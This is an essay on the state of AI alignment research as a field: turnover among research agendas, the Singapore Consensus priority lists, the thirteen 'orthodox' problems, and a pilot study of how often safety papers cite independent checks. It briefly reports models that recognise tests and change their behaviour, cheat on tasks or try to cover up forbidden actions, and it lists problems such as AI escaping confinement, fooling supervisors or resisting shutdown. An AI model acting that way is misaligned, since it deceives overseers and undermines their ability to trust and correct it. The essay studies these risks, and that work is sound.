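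The reviewers also list one paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) under two agendas, and name different authors each time. The 57 red-teaming outputs include two duplicates and a funder's list of research it would like to support. These errors do not change the ranking of the agendas, but small differences between agendas mean little. The agendas are real, since the entries name the people who work on them, and errors in titles would not affect the turnover count.

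Omissions matter more for turnover, because an agenda that the reviewers overlook appears to have ended. The first version of the 2024 edition left out Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether an AI could have something similar. He had been working on this full-time, and the reviewers added him back after he commented with a link to his plans for the following year. Without his comment, they would have counted ten disappeared agendas instead of nine. Academics who don't read the forums where the reviews appear are less likely to make such corrections, so the reviews may overcount disappearances among academic agendas.

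The reviews also depend on public information. Leech and his colleagues tried to include early and half-formed ideas, but said they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. The reviews omit agendas that companies keep secret, and readers can't tell an agenda that stops publishing because its results have become commercially valuable from one that failed. Conjecture, a company that was developing AI systems that imitate human reasoning, was still active in 2025, but the reviewers moved it to the list of organisations without public output.

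An agenda can also keep its name while its contents change. Mild optimisation, the idea that an AI should aim for a good enough result instead of the best possible one, has an entry in all three editions. Leech estimated two FTEs in 2023, and the 2025 estimate is 10 to 50. The 2025 entry lists none of the people from 2024, and it includes a Google DeepMind paper, also listed under another agenda, on a different way to stop models from exploiting their rewards. Mild optimisation counts as a survivor in the turnover table. A stricter count would follow individual researchers and the papers they cite. Someone could attempt one, since the reviewers have published their 2025 data.

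## Agreement on problems and independent checking of results

Kosoy's research agenda has lasted for years without other researchers accepting its premises or testing its results, so an agenda's survival is not evidence of agreement or independent checking. By 2026 more than 100 experts could contribute to a shared list of research priorities, but the list did not rank them, and researchers had no accepted measure of whether AI was getting safer. Outsiders check some prominent results. A small pilot study suggests that checks of ordinary papers are uncommon, but their frequency is unknown.

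### The Singapore Consensus

The broadest attempts at a common list came from two conferences in Singapore. The first, in April 2025, produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). The second, in May 2026, produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026). Each conference had more than 100 participants, from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026. Both reports had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, government safety institutes and Chinese universities.

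Twelve of the 14 people on the 2026 update's steering committee had contributed to the 2025 report, but fewer than a quarter of the roughly 106 other people named in the update had. Redwood Research, MIRI, Apollo Research, METR and the research nonprofit Transluce all had people among the contributors in 2025 but none in 2026. Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei and ByteDance appeared for the first time in 2026. The update therefore represents more of the world's AI industry and fewer of the specialist groups that shaped alignment research in 2022. Contributors to each report took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers.

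| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Topics with their own section in only one edition | Corrigibility and agent foundations; model organisms; the science of measurement | Open-weight models; AI agents; cooperation among agents |
| Loss of control | Experts disagree about how likely it is | Evidence is more concrete, but assessment is still mostly prediction |
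| Mechanistic interpretability | Offers a unique way to assess what happens inside a model | May have no practical advantage over simpler methods |

Casper and colleagues say most of the additions were made because misuse had grown, models that anyone can download had come within 3 to 12 months of the best closed ones, and companies had released many more AI agents. Societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, went from a single paragraph in 2025 to one of the four main areas.

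The editors don't explain the removals. Corrigibility, the property of letting people shut a system down or change its goals, is one of the oldest topics in alignment and a longstanding interest of MIRI's. The editors may have cut its section because its supporters weren't there, or to make space for agents. Either way, corrigibility was not a firmly shared priority.

### Whether a list of everything is agreement

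Casper and colleagues report "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities". The drafting process helps to explain this agreement. In 2025 a planning committee drafted a list of priorities from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen earlier lists, then revised it several times in response to participants' comments. Tegmark and colleagues say they tried to include topics suggested by universities, companies and civil society. Neither report describes a vote or a ranking of topics.

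With this method, two researchers can both accept a list that includes interpretability, even if one thinks interpretability is the field's best hope and the other thinks it is a distraction. The conference's web page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes the aim as identifying research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". Researchers can agree that an area is valuable without agreeing on what to fund first or what to stop funding.

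Both reports also emphasise what they call areas of mutual interest, where competitors lose little by cooperating. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. A shared filter that removes bioweapon instructions from AI training data would be similar, because no developer benefits from including them. Agreement is easiest on such topics. Whether companies should slow down is a much harder question, and both reports exclude policy research.

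The 2026 report gives the advantages and challenges of each area it lists, and some of its judgments are blunt. Casper and colleagues warn that methods for supervising very capable AI are not uniquely useful for safety, since companies could use them to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. They think the science for preventing AI-generated child abuse material is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt it. If the contributors share these judgments, that is better evidence of agreement than the list of topics is, but readers can't tell how many contributors endorse any particular sentence.

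The two reports describe alignment in almost the same words. They note that a common definition requires an AI's goals and values to match its creators' intentions. Because scientists don't know what goals today's models have, if any, most current research tries only to make AI behave as intended. This gives researchers a shared target, but it leaves out the case that most worried many early theorists, in which a system behaves well while pursuing a different goal.

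### The International AI Safety Report

Both Singapore reports build on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Tegmark and colleagues say 33 governments backed it in 2025, and Casper and colleagues put the number at 29 national governments in 2026. Part of the difference may come from how they counted, since only Casper and colleagues specify national governments.

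The 2025 edition described expert opinion on loss of control, in which advanced AI escapes human control with no clear way to regain it. Tegmark and colleagues quote its conclusion that experts broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable of this. Some experts considered loss of control implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and some considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

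Casper and colleagues cite the report for the view that current capabilities are growing but still insufficient. They also cite the 2026 edition for evidence that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. They do not repeat the passage about disagreement, but they do not indicate that the experts have since come to agree. Larsen and Lifland's disagreement about timing in 2022 was similar.

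The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", which helps explain why better evidence about current models has not settled the matter. Early measures against a risk may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Two researchers who accept the same experiments can still disagree about what to work on, because they make different guesses about future systems or fear different mistakes.

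### Thirteen "orthodox" problems

Agreement can also be tested by looking at what researchers work on. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13 problems from a 2023 list by the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, and shows which research agendas in the 2025 review could help with each. A "pivotal process" in this list is a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

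| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Agents with different goals will seek similar means, such as resources | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
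| An agent has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair | 4 |
| Humans may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Pivotal processes may require plans too complex to understand | 0 |

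The counts total 128, of which the top three problems account for 79, or 62 per cent. But even the most common problem is relevant to only 29 of the review's 74 agendas, about two in five. Researchers therefore concentrate on a few problems, but no single problem is shared by most of them.

The most popular problems have versions that researchers can study now. They can run experiments on models that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal in a new environment, or on models that mislead the person grading their answers. They cannot run similar experiments on negotiating with a superintelligence. A problem's popularity may therefore reflect how practical it is to study as much as how important researchers consider it.

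A low count can also have opposite explanations. No agenda addresses plans too complex to understand, perhaps because researchers don't know how to approach the problem, or because they no longer believe that safety depends on a single decisive plan. The counts measure agendas rather than people, and the reviewers assigned the problems themselves, so the counts are not a survey of opinion. The reviewers also call the list "noncanonical" and attribute it to one view of the field, so they evidently knew of no list that everyone would accept.

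### A pilot study of ten papers

Researchers can disagree about which problems matter and still agree on how to test a claim. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment needs stricter tests than ordinary AI research. A capability paper has to show that a system can do something, but a safety paper often has to show that it won't do something, even under attack. Average performance is weak evidence of this because the rare failures are what matter.

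To find out what alignment papers do, Navaie preregistered a study of at least 30 papers, with two people coding each one. So far he has published a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone. Four were about training on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. He checked each paper for five practices.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval for the true share |
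|---|---|---|
| States remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites an independent check of its central claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which finds every true share p that is reasonably compatible with the observed share p̂. Its limits are the solutions of

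(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) / n

where n is the number of papers and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For independent checks p̂ is 0, so the left side becomes p². Dividing both sides by p gives p = z²(1 − p)/n, which rearranges to

p = z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 13.84 = 27.8%

Navaie concludes that independent verification "cannot be common in alignment research". The data support this only weakly. A random sample of ten papers would include none that cited an independent check about 35 per cent of the time if one paper in ten cited one, and 11 per cent of the time if one in five did. The pilot makes it very unlikely that half of all papers cite such a check, but it can't show whether almost none do or a fifth do. Thirty papers with no checks would lower the upper limit on the share to 11.4 per cent.

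The interval also accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the ten papers are a random sample and that Navaie coded them correctly. He acknowledges that he cannot assess the reliability of the coding because there was only one coder, and he was coding for evidence of a gap that his own proposal is meant to fill.

The 40 per cent figure for worst-case results depends heavily on which topics were in the sample. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported such results, and none of the other six did. Interpretability is a larger part of the conference literature than of Navaie's sample, so a sample that matched the conferences would probably give a lower figure. But the pattern suggests that adversarial testing is a specialty within alignment and not a common practice across the field.

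Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on a longer set of standards. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in all four groups of papers, but his table shows averages of 0.75 to 1 in three of them. Even the higher averages imply that at most one of the eight papers had a documented outside check, because a score of 1 means strong internal checks without one. Three of the eight are among the four readings that Harvard's and Princeton's safety courses share, so even the field's core texts mostly lacked independent checks.

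### Checks that the pilot would miss

Navaie counts only checks that a paper itself cites. Replications usually come after publication, so a result that many laboratories have since reproduced would still count as unchecked. Four of the eight papers, for example, are about learning from human or AI feedback, and many companies have since built products with such methods. This is good evidence that the methods change a model's behaviour, though not that they make it safe.

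Several alignment results have had real outside checks, some of them unfavourable:

- Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders against simple baselines.
- Fithian and ErnestScribbler re-analysed METR's time-horizon data.
- Other researchers attacked "tamper-resistant" methods for removing dangerous knowledge from open models. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods withstood only a few hundred steps of further training.
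- Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Competitors have also tested one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But testing a model is different from checking a research finding. A company can learn that a rival's model flatters users without learning whether the rival's published method for reducing flattery works. Model testing has become fairly routine since 2022, but papers are still replicated only when somebody takes an interest.

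Researchers are mostly interested in checking famous results. A paper that changes what large teams do will attract critics, but any one of the thousand or so safety papers that conferences now accept each year may never attract any. A few more replication courses like Harvard's could check dozens of results a year, but this would help other researchers only if someone published the findings, including failed replications.

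Navaie's pilot also has no comparison group. He did not code ordinary machine-learning papers, which might cite no independent checks either, and he did not compare papers from 2022 with papers from 2026. His study is therefore a useful warning about current practice, but it can't show whether alignment is worse than neighbouring fields or whether it has improved. A better test would be to take a random sample of papers from 2023, search for every later attempt to reproduce them, and count how many succeeded.

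### No accepted measure of progress

Capabilities researchers can at least argue about a common graph, METR's time horizon, but safety has no equivalent. Gavin Leech, who started the annual reviews, wrote at the end of 2025 that he wished he could put a number on the year's net change in safety, but couldn't. Doing so would mean weighing the growth in dangerous capabilities against everything that alignment and control methods had achieved. He thought the newest models refused more harmful requests and followed instructions better, but they also cheated more on tasks and recognised tests far more often, which made the improvements harder to trust.

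Boaz Barak, who taught Harvard's course and works at OpenAI, was more willing to describe a trend. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he wrote that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, across several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written rules for behaviour. But he thought alignment was improving too slowly to match the growing stakes, and he listed dishonesty, cheating and vulnerability to attack as unsolved problems. He presents the graphs as his intuitions, not as plots of data.

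The two views are compatible, because Barak describes how often models behave well, while Leech asks whether the overall danger has changed. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but people give it ten times as much high-stakes work, the expected number of serious failures is five times as high, even though the model is better aligned. A single measure of safety would have to include both the model's behaviour and what people let it do.

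Barak's optimism also depends on models remaining fairly honest. People can no longer check everything models do, but he thinks alignment can still improve because models can monitor one another and have shown little sign of scheming or colluding. If that changed, he writes, it would become hard even to measure alignment. The break-in at Hugging Face and the Claude models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions make it look less likely that models will remain fairly honest. Neither case shows models colluding with their monitors, but both make it risky to assume that good test results mean good behaviour.

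Narrow measures have been more successful. One is how much further training it takes to undo the safeguards on an open model. Tegmark and colleagues reported in 2025 that dozens of training steps were often enough, and a year later Casper and colleagues put the figure at several hundred for the best safeguards. The figures come from different attacks, so the increase may not be real progress, but rival groups could also measure their results in training steps. Casper and colleagues also report that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their models' safeguards, although participants in one competition still made more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products. Steady progress on many such measures might still not show whether AI as a whole was becoming safer.

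### Gaps in the theory of training

Researchers could combine such measures more easily if they had a theory of how training produces good or bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe methods that work without one. In a study they cite, removing text about biological hazards from a model's early training data made the model more than ten times as resistant to later learning dangerous skills as other safeguards did. But they say researchers don't know which abilities this works for, or how the training data determines what a model can do.

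A theory could organise a research programme if it predicted how a change in training would affect a model's behaviour. For example, it might predict whether a wider variety of training tasks makes a model more or less likely to cheat. Rival groups could then test the prediction by varying the tasks and measuring how often the model cheats.

Such a theory would look more like a paradigm if researchers who had no part in developing it used it to predict results they didn't already know. Early enthusiasm would not be enough, since interpretability researchers were also enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders but lost confidence in them within about two years.

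### Whether a safety discipline needs a paradigm

Alignment may not need a single theory. Kuhn allowed that medicine could organise itself around a social need, and Navaie makes a related argument about evidence. A clinical trial can't cover every patient or remove every risk, but shared rules for running and reporting trials make claims about drugs more reliable and easier to challenge. He proposes similar rules for alignment, which researchers with different theories could all follow. The requirements would be stricter for claims that a company will use to justify releasing a model.

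Navaie also draws on Kuhn's later account of how scientists choose between theories. Kuhn says they have no fixed procedure but share values such as accuracy, consistency and breadth of application, which they can weigh differently. Navaie would add a margin of safety in the worst case to these values. On this view, a field becomes a discipline partly by agreeing on what counts as a good reason, and the debates in Princeton's course give students practice in this.

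The comparison with medicine works best for harms that people can already observe. Doctors used effective drugs long before they understood how the drugs worked, because they could see whether patients recovered. Researchers can likewise measure whether a safeguard reduces cyberattacks or whether a training method makes a chatbot less likely to encourage self-harm. They can do this without agreeing on what a model's goals are, as long as they agree on which outcomes to measure and make fair comparisons.

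Independent checking works much less well for systems that don't yet exist. No trial can show how a superintelligence would behave, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently once the test is over. Researchers then have to infer how later models will behave from today's, which requires a theory about what will stay the same. Wentworth was worried about this problem in 2021, and better standards of evidence would not remove it. Alignment could therefore become a practical discipline for current AI while remaining pre-paradigmatic about the systems that first motivated it.

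Even the practical discipline would need somebody to pay for the checking. A company that invites hostile replication bears a cost that its competitors do not, so Navaie doubts that voluntary rules will spread. He suggests that conferences require outside checks for the most important safety claims, and that funders reserve 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent results. For the first round of Britain's Alignment Project, that would have been £1.4 million to £2.7 million, enough to pay a university researcher £90,000 a year for 15 to 30 years. If each replication took three months, the money would fund about 60 to 120 checks, several times as many as Navaie has planned for his full study.
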